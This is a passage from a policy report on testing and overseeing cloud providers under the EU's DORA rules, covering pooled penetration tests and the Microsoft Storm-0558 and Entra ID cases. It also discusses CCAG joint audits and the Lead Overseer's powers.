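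Pooling reduces this risk only if it replaces attacks that would have gone just as deep into the provider's systems. If ten banks would each have attacked the provider's lower layers, one pooled test exposes the hospital to one such attack instead of ten. But the providers' standing rules would have kept the ten banks inside their own tenants. A pooled test must include the provider's relevant underlying systems, so it would expose the hospital to a danger that the separate tests would not.

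That extra risk may still be worth taking, since a criminal could attack the same systems without limits. But whether pooling "mitigates risk for customers", as AWS claims, depends on what the banks would otherwise have done.

### Too many separate tests

A provider with thousands of customers cannot give each one its own test. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, makes a similar argument about subcontractors in its *Second batch of policy products under the Digital Operational Resilience Act* (2024). It describes public cloud as a "one-to-many" service and argues that a provider cannot let each financial firm dictate a subcontractor's security terms, because the provider may have contracts with hundreds of firms but only one with that subcontractor.

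Unlike a permanent contract term, a test for one bank doesn't require the provider to change its service for everyone else. There are also far fewer banks that must undergo TLPTs than there are customers, and not every test has to include the cloud.

Even so, the requests could add up. If 60 firms each included the same provider's systems in a TLPT once every three years, the provider would face 20 tests a year. If each lasted the minimum 12 weeks, four or five would be under way at any time. The provider's defenders might start to assume that an alarm was probably another test, making a real intruder easier to miss.

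If the same 60 firms formed ten pools of six, the provider would face three or four attacks a year. Pooling therefore addresses this objection better than it addresses any of the others, if enough banks can align their test dates.

### Confidentiality and written findings

A tester inside a shared cloud might see other customers' data and would also learn how the provider had built its defences. Microsoft already requires testers who access data by accident to stop, tell Microsoft and delete what they obtained. A pool could adopt the same rule. It could also plant a dummy key or record, as in the three-bank example, so testers can prove how far they got without taking anything real.

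The provider's own secrets are harder to protect because the banks want the test to produce findings about those secrets. Some standing terms are unsuitable for such a test. AWS treats the results of a DDoS simulation, and even the fact that the customer ran it, as AWS's confidential information. An earlier edition of Microsoft's testing rules required anyone who reported a valid vulnerability to keep it from all third parties until Microsoft had fixed it.

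A TLPT could not follow either rule unchanged, because its findings have to reach the banks and their authorities, sometimes before the provider has fixed the weaknesses. The pool's written agreement would have to permit these disclosures. It could follow SIFMA's suggestion that a bank keep the provider's information confidential except where the law or a regulator requires disclosure.

AWS also called the attack scenarios and remediation plans from TLPTs extremely sensitive. It wanted authorities to share vulnerability details only with those who need to know, and only through secure electronic channels. It asked for a classification system for such documents, so that a vulnerability scan or a TLPT result would have the same protection wherever an authority kept it.

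The concern is reasonable. Someone who steals a report about one bank may learn how to attack that bank, but an unrepaired weakness in a provider's key-management system could endanger every tenant that relies on it.

Pooling can make this danger worse because more organisations have a claim to see the same finding. In the three-bank example, three banks and three authorities were among those who read the finding about the provider. Separate tests would have produced more reports, but those reports would have contained little about provider-run systems if the testers had stayed inside the banks' tenants.

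As a compromise, the designated entity's control team and the lead authority could inspect the full attack route on a system that the provider controls. The other banks would receive the severity of the weakness, its root cause and the date of the repair. The drawback is that they would have to trust a competitor's judgement that the repair was good enough. But if the provider showed the route to nobody outside the company, all the banks would again have to rely on its word.

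### The providers' own red teams

Providers can also argue that they already test their systems far more often than banks could. Microsoft has a red team and AWS runs internal tests. Providers also receive reports from outside researchers, whom they sometimes pay a fee (a bug bounty). Microsoft's *M365 Bounty Program* pays between $300 and $20,000 for qualifying reports about certain online services. Google has a similar reward programme, and AWS takes reports through a vulnerability disclosure programme on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers.

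These programmes have advantages over a pooled test. A provider's red team can work throughout the year, knows the systems well and can attack layers that no customer may touch. A bug bounty attracts many people with different skills. One testing firm with 12 or 16 weeks is unlikely to search as widely.

But a bug bounty cannot show how a full attack would unfold. Microsoft's rules require researchers, like customers' testers, to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw.

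Microsoft's own red team can keep going, so its work is closer to a TLPT, but banks have little independent evidence about it. Microsoft chooses the targets, employs both the attackers and the defenders, and decides which results to release, and no TLPT authority approves the scope. If Microsoft reports that its red team found no serious weakness, a bank can't tell whether the team spent an afternoon or three months attacking the key-management system.

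A pooled test gives banks some of that evidence. Without one, outsiders judge a provider's red team mostly by the weaknesses it misses. The test need not duplicate the provider's work, because the provider's staff on the control team could point out weaknesses that the red team has already found. The outside testers could then check the repairs and spend their remaining time on systems the red team has neglected.

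## Two failures that customers could not have tested for

Microsoft attacks its own cloud to look for weaknesses, but outsiders were the first to notice two serious failures in its identity systems. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations. In 2025, a researcher working from his own tenant found a flaw that would have let him take over almost any other tenant. Both failures were in systems that Microsoft runs, so customers' precautions could do little to stop an attack.

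### How one key opened so many mailboxes

After someone signs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that other services accept as proof of who the user is. The system signs each token with a secret key, and a service such as email checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens for any user without knowing their password.

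The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes such a theft. The Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully. Microsoft calls the hackers Storm-0558, and the Board links them to the Chinese government.

Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, and had planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft still replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert to warn staff that an active key was getting old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

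A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. However, customers had asked for one place where their software could look up Microsoft's current signing keys, so Microsoft created a list that covered both its consumer and business systems. It did not adequately update the software that checks tokens, so some applications, including mail, accepted either kind of key. With the stolen key, Storm-0558 could get into almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. According to the Board, the theft would not have affected any business or government customer without the checking flaw.

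Other providers had designed their systems to limit this kind of damage. The Board found that Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can recognise one that it never issued. At AWS, each signature authorises only one action. The Board recommends that providers consider separate keys for each customer, so that one stolen key would not give access to every customer's accounts.

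Besides the 22 organisations, the hackers got into 503 related personal accounts. They read the mail of the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They could have taken far more, but Microsoft believes they chose few targets to reduce the chance of detection. It is also confident they attacked only Exchange Online, although the key would have worked on other applications.

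### A customer raised the alarm

The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023. The next day, an alert its staff had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. According to the Board, few if any of the other victims had bought that licence. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft a week later that it had also been breached. It could not get the same log for the preceding weeks because Microsoft had not collected it. The Board recommends that providers include such logs at no extra charge.

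Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device. On 26 June, ten days after the State Department's report, it realised that they were forging tokens. They had been doing so since at least mid-May, and Microsoft's own monitoring had not detected it.

Microsoft has not established how the hackers got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023, it published the explanation it considered most probable, which was that a system had crashed and saved the key in a diagnostic file, and that the file then reached a less protected network, where the hackers found it through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence that such a file had contained the key, but did not correct its statement until March 2024.

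Storm-0558 did use an engineer's account to enter Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. The engineer came from a company that Microsoft had bought, and the hackers had probably compromised the engineer's laptop before the purchase. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the stolen key but has no direct evidence. It also lacks the logs that would show when the key left its systems, and the Board could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

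The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. This conclusion rests on more than hindsight, because the Board compared Microsoft with other providers and found that at least one major provider already used each of the safeguards it recommends. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, credited Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant efforts to improve since then, including the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme it announced in November 2023.

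### The flaw in Entra ID

Entra ID is the identity service that organisations use to sign in to Microsoft 365, Azure and many other applications. Each organisation has its own tenant with its own users and administrators, but the same Microsoft systems check every tenant's tokens. The tenants stay separate only if those systems also check which tenant a token came from.

*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes a system that failed to do this properly. Microsoft's services use special tokens to act on a user's behalf when they exchange data with one another. An old programming interface accepted such tokens from the wrong tenant. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, could therefore use a token from his own test tenant to act as any user in another tenant, including an administrator with full control. The victim's rules about who could sign in, and from where, did not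 apply to these tokens, so no setting would have protected the victim.

Mollema found the flaw in July 2025 while preparing conference talks. He was trying variations of a token, and Microsoft's system accepted one that he expected it to reject. He confirmed the result in other test tenants he had access to and reported it the same day, 14 July. The next day Microsoft asked him to stop testing, and on 17 July it deployed a fix worldwide. It issued a public notice, CVE-2025-55241, on 4 September, and Mollema published his account on 17 September. He could not test the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments.

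Microsoft's internal records showed no abuse, according to Mollema. Customers could not fully check this themselves, because an intruder who only read a tenant's directory through the old interface would have left no log in that tenant. Changes usually left a record, but they would have looked like a real administrator's work to defenders who didn't know what to look for. The conclusion that there was no abuse therefore depends mainly on Microsoft's own monitoring, which had missed forged tokens two years earlier. That monitoring is better evidence against a wave of takeovers, which would have left traces in many tenants, than against a few quiet intrusions.

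Practical 365, a site for administrators of Microsoft systems, points out that the flaw went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative. The programme may have removed many other weaknesses, but Microsoft, which had strong reason to examine its identity systems after 2023, still learned of this one from a researcher who had no access to its code.

### Similar failures at Google and Amazon

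Google's Apigee service passes requests between a company's users and its internal systems. *GatewayToHeaven* describes how Amiad and his colleagues at Focal Security, a security firm, used their own Apigee tenant to reach other tenants' data. Google gave each customer separate resources, but one component in every tenant could also access storage shared by all tenants. That storage held access logs, which could include the tokens of a customer's users. Amiad argues that if a bank used Apigee for money transfers, a thief might have found a token there and sent money in a bank customer's name.

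Focal Security sells assessments of cloud systems, so it has an interest in making such flaws sound dangerous. However, the official description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-13292* (2025), confirms that an attacker could read and alter other organisations' logs and analytics data. Google fixed the flaw without asking customers to do anything. Amiad's *Preemptively Mitigating Cross-Tenant Vulnerabilities* reports no known exploitation.

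Google then had to repair the same service again. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes another flaw in the service's analytics system, which could let an attacker use Google's own software to read other tenants' files. Google fixed it on 12 June 2026, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-12879 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Amiad also reported cross-tenant flaws in three other Google services, including Vertex AI, which customers use to build and run AI models.

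At Amazon, the weakness was in how AWS builds software. AWS publishes some of its code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and runs automatic builds when people propose changes. In four projects, its filter for deciding whose changes could start a build was too loose. In *CodeBreach*, the cloud security company Wiz reports that its researchers used this to gain full control of one project. That project's code goes into the AWS Console, the website where customers manage their cloud accounts. Wiz argues that an attacker could have slipped malicious code into the Console and endangered every AWS account.

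AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms the faulty filters but reports no effect on customers and no sign that anyone else had exploited them. The two accounts are compatible because Wiz describes what an attacker might have done but stopped before trying it. Neither account shows whether AWS would have caught malicious code before it reached the Console. AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours of Wiz's report in August 2025, and both companies published their accounts on 15 January 2026.

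According to Wiz, an attacker had already exploited a similar mistake in July 2025 to insert malicious code into an extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. Users downloaded the extension, but the code failed because of a typing error.

None of these cases involved getting from a virtual machine into the host computer beneath it, the route that the imaginary bank's testers had to avoid. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports such a case at DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, where researchers read 127 gigabytes of the host's memory from one virtual machine.

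### Which tests could have found them?

The discoveries at Microsoft, Google and AWS are well documented, but we can only infer what tests that nobody ran would have found. The likely results are below.

| Failure | Tenant's own test | Audit | Pooled test | Provider's red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old signing key still active, then stolen | No | Could have found the old key | Perhaps, if testers could search for keys | Perhaps |
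| Consumer key accepted for business mail | No, without the key | Unlikely | Yes, if the provider supplied a suitable token | Yes |
| Entra ID accepted another tenant's tokens | Possible, but outside an ordinary test | Could have found the missing logs | Possible | Well placed, but Microsoft missed it |
| Apigee component had access to shared storage | Possible, but outside an ordinary test | Could have found the excessive access | Possible | Well placed |
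| Loose build filters at AWS | The filters were outside any tenant | Yes, if the auditor checked them | Only if software building was in scope | Yes |

A bank could not have discovered the weakness in Microsoft's signing system by attacking its own mailboxes, but it could have tested its own alarms. After the theft, the US cybersecurity agency CISA tried to recreate the attack. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, CISA could not forge a token without the stolen key, but it could imitate the way the hackers had read mail and confirm that the premium log recorded it. A bank that had run a similar exercise earlier might have discovered that it lacked the log. It would then have been better able to detect the theft of its mail, though not to prevent it.

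The Entra ID flaw is a harder case, because Mollema did find it from a tenant. Microsoft's rules would have let a bank hire someone to do the same, but few banks would use a TLPT to look for unknown flaws in a provider's software. A tester who found one would have had to stop there, as Mollema did.

**Auditors** would have been most likely to catch the old key. A list of active keys and their creation dates would have shown that Microsoft had stopped replacing them. But the Board found that US government security requirements did not consistently demand sound key management, so an auditor checking against them might not have asked for the list and could have issued a clean report while the key was still active. After Wiz's report, AWS checked its other open-source projects for the same mistake, which shows that an audit can work well once someone knows what to look for.

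**Microsoft's own red team** could have read the code that checks tokens and tried a consumer token on a business mailbox. Neither the Board nor Mollema reports whether the team had ever examined these systems. It may have examined them and missed the flaws, or it may have been testing other systems. A customer would want to know which, because Microsoft would need better testers in the first case and a different choice of targets in the second.

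A pooled test might have come close to reproducing the stolen-key attack. In the three-bank example, testers start from an engineer's account and look for a dummy key. If Microsoft's suspicion about the 2021 intrusion is right, Storm-0558 did roughly the same. Microsoft could also have given the testers a token signed with a consumer key and let them try it on mailboxes the banks had set up for the test. This would have exposed the flaw in the token checks and shown whether Microsoft noticed the false token, without opening another customer's mail.

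But the banks would have had to think of including a consumer login system they do not buy. Before 2023, an authority might reasonably have accepted that Microsoft's consumer accounts were not among the "relevant" underlying systems that a pooled test must include. The people who choose the scope can leave out a dangerous connection because they don't know it exists.

A test every three years can also miss flaws that appear and are fixed between tests. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14934* (2026) reproduces Google's record of a flaw in BigQuery (its data analysis service) and two related products. The flaw let one customer take over other customers' repositories from October 2025 until Google fixed it on 10 May 2026. A pool that finished its attack in September 2025 would have been too early to find it, and its next test would not have been due until 2028.

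## Joint audits of cloud providers by banks

An auditor could have spotted Microsoft's outdated signing key, but few banks could send their own auditors to Microsoft to look for it. Since 2017, European banks and insurers have examined the hyperscalers together, in what EU rules call a pooled audit. Their auditors inspect the provider-run systems that customers' testers may not attack, but don't try to break into them.

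### The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group

Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG) in June 2017 because it wanted to move regulated work to American clouds. In HashiCorp's *Agile with compliance*, a talk transcript, Christian Tuffers, who co-founded Deutsche Börse's cloud team, says regulators were sceptical but supportive. They insisted that the company have, and use, an unrestricted right to audit its providers. Tuffers says that when Deutsche Börse first asked an American hyperscaler for a full audit, the request was "not compatible with their culture". Deutsche Börse was also too small to audit AWS or Microsoft by itself.

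The group piloted its method on AWS in the second half of 2017. *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group* (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018) divides the participants in that pilot into "crew members", who did the fieldwork, and "passengers", who helped design the audit. For its first full audit, of Microsoft Azure, the group admitted only crew members. The group finished that audit in 2018 and planned to audit Microsoft every year, according to Deutsche Börse Group's *Deutsche Börse and Microsoft reach a significant milestone for cloud adoption* (2019). Tuffers later said that the members audited all three hyperscalers annually.

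The first members were German; Dutch, Italian and Spanish banks joined later. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021), Google's account of its 2020 audit, gives the membership as 39 banks and insurers. AWS put the number at more than 50 after its 2022 audit.

By July 2025, the CCAG had become a not-for-profit association. AWS announced that month that the group had completed its 2024 audit and begun its 2025 audit. The public learns about these audits mainly from the providers, which choose when to publish. AWS News Feed's *AWS successfully completes CCAG 2024 pooled audit with European financial institutions* (2025) dates the notice of the 2023 audit to January 2024, 18 months before the notice of the 2024 audit. A missing notice would therefore be weak evidence that a later audit had stalled.

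The CCAG is no longer the only such group. AWS completed a first joint audit with German insurers in 2024, through their trade association, the GDV. WCIT (2025), a City of London livery company for people who work in technology, announced a pooled cloud audit with the accounting firm Grant Thornton for British and global banks. Each new group lets more banks take part, but also brings back some of the duplicated work that pooling was meant to remove.

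### How an audit runs

To join an audit, a bank must be the provider's customer and have unrestricted audit rights in its own contract. It must also supply at least one auditor and one legal contact. The bank signs the group's general collaboration agreement, and the provider waives its confidentiality terms so that the participants can discuss what they find. The participants in each audit then sign a second agreement on its scope and how much work each will do.

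The group and the provider agree on a very broad scope and timetable at the start. The auditors then rank the most serious risks, write the detailed plan themselves and send the provider a letter with the scope, the dates, the participants' names and a first request for documents.

According to Girg and Bahnemann, the audit concentrates on what the provider manages, from the data centres and hardware up to the virtualisation layer, along with the provider's platform, services and staff access. The auditors work from the Cloud Controls Matrix, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance's list of security controls for cloud services. For the 2023 audit of AWS, they chose areas including identity and access, software changes, logging, and encryption and key management. They looked at individual services, such as virtual machine rental, in regions that financial firms use, such as Frankfurt.

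During fieldwork, the auditors read documents, check samples, interview the provider's specialists and visit its sites. They divide the areas among themselves but share all plans, evidence and reports, so each bank can form its own opinion. The provider checks their observations for factual errors before receiving the final report. Each bank then decides how serious each observation is for its own business.

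**Staffing and costs.** A bank can use outside auditors for its share of the work, but it directs them itself. The CCAG does not hire one audit firm for everyone. In 2018, every participant covered its own costs, including travel. In a later talk advertised on BrightTALK, Commerzbank auditors who take part in the group described a "compensation structure that reflects the collective audit effort". Banks that do more of the shared work may therefore be compensated by those that do less.

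Girg and Bahnemann use invented numbers to illustrate how pooling reduces the provider's work. Suppose two banks each need an audit that takes the provider 100 units of work, and 80 of those units are the same for both. Separate audits would take 200 units, while a pooled audit would take 120, made up of the 80 shared units and 20 more for each bank. With the same split, 50 banks would need 1,080 units instead of 5,000. The calculation leaves out the work of coordinating 50 banks, but it shows why a provider would rather be audited by the group than by each bank separately.

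**Duration.** The 2020 audit of Google took about six months and was entirely remote because of the pandemic. The 2022 and 2024 audits of AWS both ran from February to December. In 2024, the auditors did all their fieldwork on site, at two AWS locations in Europe and North America. A TLPT can take longer than either AWS audit.

### The legal basis

Pinsent Masons notes that the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Supervisory Authority for banks, had supported pooled audits in its earlier guidance on cloud outsourcing. The EBA's 2019 guidelines extended this to outsourcing more generally. According to the summary in *Guidelines on outsourcing* (Rummel, 2019), banks may audit a provider jointly, using their own staff or a third party they appoint. They can also use certificates and the provider's audit reports, but should not rely solely on these over time. When several clients share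 a system, the auditors must avoid creating material risks to another client's service or data.

The equivalent rule for cloud services is now in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773*, which supplements DORA. For contracts covering ICT services that support critical or important functions, Article 8 requires a bank to use its own internal audit or an auditor it appoints and, "where appropriate", pooled audits and pooled ICT testing, including TLPTs.

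A bank can get a pooled audit more easily than a pooled TLPT, although the regulation puts both in the same clause. To rely on a provider's certificates or audit reports, the bank must have a contractual right to carry out individual and pooled audits "at its discretion", at an agreed frequency. A provider whose contract includes this right can negotiate over dates and documents but cannot decline the audit. A pooled TLPT requires the provider's written agreement and an expectation of harm to customers outside DORA's scope.

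The regulation is also written for pooled work performed by the banks or a third party they appoint. That fits the CCAG well but a pooled TLPT poorly, because under Article 26(4) of DORA the provider hires the testers. For a TLPT, the more specific rule in DORA itself should prevail. A pooled audit also does not count as a TLPT, so a bank that sends auditors to AWS every year must still undergo a TLPT if its authority requires one.

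In July 2025, EBA (2025) proposed replacing its 2019 outsourcing guidelines with new ones for non-ICT services. According to Linklaters' *EBA to extend its outsourcing guidelines to cover all third party risks*, these would cover risks outside DORA. DORA alone would then govern banks' cloud audits.

### Why the providers agreed

Read, a commentator quoted in Computer Weekly, said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "would just not accept" unfettered access to virtually everything they do. The three companies did accept the EBA's alternatives, including pooled audits, which let a provider prepare for the auditors' visit and keep its own staff in charge of the systems.

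The providers also had a commercial reason to agree to audits. European banks could not move important work to a cloud without audit rights they could use, so a provider that refused would have lost customers. Deutsche Börse signed a contract with Microsoft for regulated work after the CCAG had audited Azure. Google Cloud describes an audit on behalf of South Korean financial firms as a "critical requirement" before they migrated to its cloud.

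AWS now offers EU financial firms a standard contract addendum that addresses the EBA's requirements, and holds events to help customers with their audits. Customer audits seemed alien to a hyperscaler's culture in 2017 but have since become a routine part of selling cloud services.

This history gives some hope for pooled tests, since providers' first objections to audits did not last. But regulators had made audit rights a condition of outsourcing important work, whereas a bank can keep its cloud contract without ever holding a pooled test. A test attack can also damage a shared system in ways that reading its access records cannot. Commercial pressure alone may therefore not be enough to persuade providers to accept pooled tests.

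### What an audit and a test each find

A pooled audit and a pooled test may examine the same systems, but they produce different evidence.

| | Pooled audit | Pooled test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The provider receives the scope, dates and participants' names in writing | A few of the provider's people know; its defenders do not |
| Access to live systems | The provider's staff show the auditors records and sometimes the systems themselves | Testers attack live systems within agreed limits |
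| What counts as a finding | A control that is missing, badly designed or not working in the evidence examined | A weakness the testers used, how far it took them and whether anyone noticed |
| Who sees the report | The participating banks, their regulators and the provider | The provider, the banks and their TLPT authorities, with limits on sensitive details |
| Harm from a mistake | Mostly a leak of confidential documents | A leak, an outage, or damage to another customer's data |

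In the three-bank example, the provider's engineers could see more systems than their jobs required. An auditor could find this by comparing a sample of engineers' permissions with their duties. If 30 of 100 engineers had too much access, the auditor would know that the problem was common. Testers with one engineer's account would not learn how common it was, but they could show that the extra access led to an encryption key and that nobody stopped them for weeks. The provider could use the audit to correct everyone's permissions and the test to decide how urgently to do so.

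Advance notice weakens an audit less than it would weaken a test. A provider could tidy up its current permissions before the auditors arrived, but it would be harder to fake a year of approval records.

Confidentiality is also easier to manage in an audit than in a pooled test, where AFME expected banks to be reluctant to show competitors their weaknesses. In a CCAG audit, the banks share only findings about the provider. Each bank has to audit its own tenant separately, so the Polish bank in the example would not have to tell the Swedish bank about its careless permissions.

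The audit's main practical advantage is that the auditors don't need to change anything in the provider's systems. An auditor who misreads a log won't disrupt a hospital that uses the same cloud. The auditors still collect sensitive material about the provider's defences, so a stolen report could help an attacker. But the provider can limit that danger by showing evidence through a secure portal, as AWS did in 2023, whereas limits on a live attack reduce what the testers can learn.

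### Weaknesses of joint audits

The provider helps set the broad scope, and Girg and Bahnemann say that its capacity and readiness affect which audits come first. AWS also trained the auditors in its services before the 2023 audit. These arrangements could lead the auditors to look where AWS expects. However, the group can point out that it writes the detailed plan itself, and that auditors who don't understand a system will ask poor questions about it. The auditors would be more independent if they also drew on outside researchers' reports, such as those about Entra ID and Apigee.

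The auditors also depend on the provider to find the right people and documents. In remarks that AWS published after the 2022 audit, CCAG members thanked its audit staff for "exercising constant pressure for the timely delivery of information". Their thanks suggest that other parts of AWS did not always deliver promptly.

**Dependence on documents.** Christina Hepp, who headed IT auditing at Commerzbank, said that the auditors in the 2020 Google audit verified documentation, reviewed samples and interviewed specialists. She also praised Google's transparency about its live systems, so the auditors did not rely on policies alone. A sample can still miss an isolated mistake. AWS found the faulty build filters in four of its projects, and an auditor who sampled only other projects would have missed them.

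The Stack reports that banks have also complained about lacking access to the results of cloud providers' own resilience and security tests. An auditor who could read those results would learn what the provider's red team had attacked and whether the provider had fixed the weaknesses. This would offer some of the benefits of a pooled test without a second attack on the live cloud.

**Members' differing needs.** A payments firm may care most about outages and a private bank about secrecy, but they have to agree on one scope. The CCAG lets each member judge the shared evidence for itself, and members can use their individual audit rights to examine whatever the group left out. Those rights are less useful to the smaller firms, which joined because they could not afford to audit a hyperscaler alone.

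The pooled audits have not ended repetition either. FINOS's *Common Cloud Controls* (2026) says financial firms still ask the same questions about cloud controls in different formats. This complaint is about cloud assurance in general, and FINOS, a non-profit that promotes open-source software in finance, offers its own standard as the remedy. ECUC's *About us*, from a coalition of financial firms that use the cloud, calls the joint audits "highly efficient". Both may be right, because a shared audit can save a great deal of work and still leave each bank with many forms to fill in.

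It is harder to judge how much the audits have improved security, because the results of the AWS audits go only to the participants and their regulators. The group's rules also bar it from sharing provider-specific results with members who did not take part. Microsoft's stolen signing key stayed active for about two years after its planned retirement. If the CCAG kept to its plan of annual audits, it examined Microsoft at least once in that period. Outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors had no reason to look at a consumer login system or reported the old key without getting it replaced.

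The CCAG cannot order a provider to fix a weakness that the auditors find. The banks have to press the provider for repairs themselves, separately or as a group. At Deutsche Börse, Tuffers's team does this, and he says it has to "chase the cloud service providers" after each audit.

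## EU oversight of critical providers

The three European Supervisory Authorities can now press the largest ICT providers for repairs, as banks already do. Once they designate a provider as critical to EU finance, they can demand its documents, question its representatives and enter its European offices without its consent. But they can't order it to repair a weakness, and DORA gives them no explicit power to send testers into its systems.

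### How a provider becomes critical

DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts for ICT services. Their supervisors collect these registers and pass them to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which look for the providers that EU finance depends on most. In their July 2025 guide, *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, the authorities explain that they first apply six quantitative criteria to the registers, then five qualitative ones to the providers that remain.

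Under Article 31 of DORA, the agencies must consider how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services and how important its financial customers are. They must also consider how far those customers rely on the provider for critical functions and how hard it would be to replace. Reliance through a subcontractor counts too, so a bank that uses Murex's hosted software on AWS adds to the case for designating AWS, even if the bank has no cloud contract of its own.

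DORA exempts some providers from oversight, however important they are. They include banks that sell ICT services to other banks, technology companies that serve only their own financial group, and providers that work in a single member state for firms active only there. A provider that the agencies leave off the list of critical providers can apply to join it, and the agencies then have six months to decide.

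A provider that meets the criteria has six weeks to respond in writing before the agencies designate it. Katten's *ESAs publish guide on oversight of critical ICT third party service providers* reports that the agencies had planned to notify providers of their assessments by the end of July 2025. The six weeks and a further 30 days for follow-up questions would have taken the process into October, so the publication of the first list of designated providers on 18 November wasn't necessarily delayed.

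ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the list on behalf of all three agencies. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reported that the 19 companies include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A list reproduced by PwC gives the legal names of these three as Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl, Google Cloud EMEA Limited and Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited. The others include Bloomberg, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and the data-centre company Equinix. Murex, the one provider publicly known to have taken part in a pooled test, is not on the list and is therefore outside this oversight.

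The legal names on the list may matter. DORA assesses a provider's importance across its whole group, but it is less clear whether the other rules, such as those on penalties, apply to the group or only to the listed company. According to the guide, the agencies designate the parent company "where applicable" and can oversee all the subsidiaries that provide the relevant services. Yet the list includes a European company for each hyperscaler, whereas IBM appears as International Business Machine Corporation.

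Financial firms may use a critical provider established outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. For the first 19 providers designated, that period ends in November 2026. The rule gives EU officials someone to deal with, but it doesn't require the provider to move its engineers or its identity system to Europe.

### What the Lead Overseer can demand

Each critical provider has a Lead Overseer, the agency responsible for the financial firms that hold the largest share of assets among the provider's customers. For example, if a cloud provider's customers were banks with €20 trillion in assets, insurers with €6 trillion and investment funds with €3 trillion, the Lead Overseer would be the EBA, which covers banks. The choice affects who signs the decisions more than who does the work, because the three agencies put their oversight staff under one director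 in October 2024.

A joint examination team helps oversee each provider. Its members come from the three agencies and from the authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers, so someone who supervises a bank's use of a cloud may also examine the cloud. The provider's fees cover the whole cost of this oversight, but it can't choose its overseers or offer them another contract, so they have less reason to be lenient than testers hired by a provider for a pooled test.

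Every year, the team assesses the provider's risks and drafts an oversight plan. The provider then has 15 days to explain how the plan might affect customers outside DORA, such as the hospital in the three-bank example. Article 33 lists what the Lead Overseer must assess, including building security, incident handling and the provider's own testing. The oversight concerns services to financial firms, so it doesn't cover an AI developer that rents the same cloud, although the developer would benefit if the overseers got a shared system repaired.

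The text of DORA on EUR-Lex gives the Lead Overseer these powers:

| Power | What it allows | Daily penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | Ask for information, which the provider may withhold but must not falsify | No |
| Request by decision | Require information by a deadline | Yes |
| General investigation | Examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives and request records of telephone and data traffic | Yes |
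| Inspection | Enter business premises and seal premises or records | Yes |
| Progress report | Ask what the provider has done about a recommendation | Yes |
| Recommendation | Advise the provider to change its security, its contract terms or its subcontracting | No |

Requests for information can go far beyond the compliance documents that providers offer their customers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/295* (2025) lists what the Lead Overseer may request, including minutes of the provider's management body, results from its vulnerability scanners and extracts from its live systems. An overseer with this power could have spotted Microsoft's outdated signing key if it had asked about consumer logins.

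Inspections can also be less predictable than a CCAG audit. The Lead Overseer normally gives reasonable notice, but it can inspect without notice in an emergency or if a warning would make the inspection ineffective. An unannounced inspector might see how the provider's staff handle administrator accounts on an ordinary day but, like an auditor, would not learn whether the staff would notice an intruder.

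**Penalties.** If the provider does not comply with a binding request, an investigation, an inspection or a request for a progress report, the Lead Overseer must impose a daily penalty. It has to wait at least 30 days after notifying the provider of the measure, and it must hear the provider first. The most it can charge is:

Maximum daily penalty = 1% × (worldwide turnover in the previous business year ÷ 365)

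The penalty stops when the provider complies, or after six months at the latest. A provider with an annual worldwide turnover of €36.5 billion has an average daily turnover of €100 million, so it could owe up to €1 million a day. Over six months, or about 182 days, the maximum would be about €182 million, roughly half a percent of a year's turnover.

This is a large sum for a late document, but a company the size of a hyperscaler could pay it. The amount also depends on whose turnover counts. DORA refers to the critical provider's worldwide turnover, and Article 35 does not mention the group. If only a European subsidiary's turnover of €7.3 billion counted, the maximum in the same example would fall to €200,000 a day. The Lead Overseer could argue, however, that it designated the subsidiary as the group's representative.

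### A provider that refuses

Suppose the Lead Overseer suspects that engineers at this provider can access systems they don't need for their jobs. On 1 March, it sends a simple request for the provider's red-team reports on its key-management system. The provider declines, as it is allowed to do.

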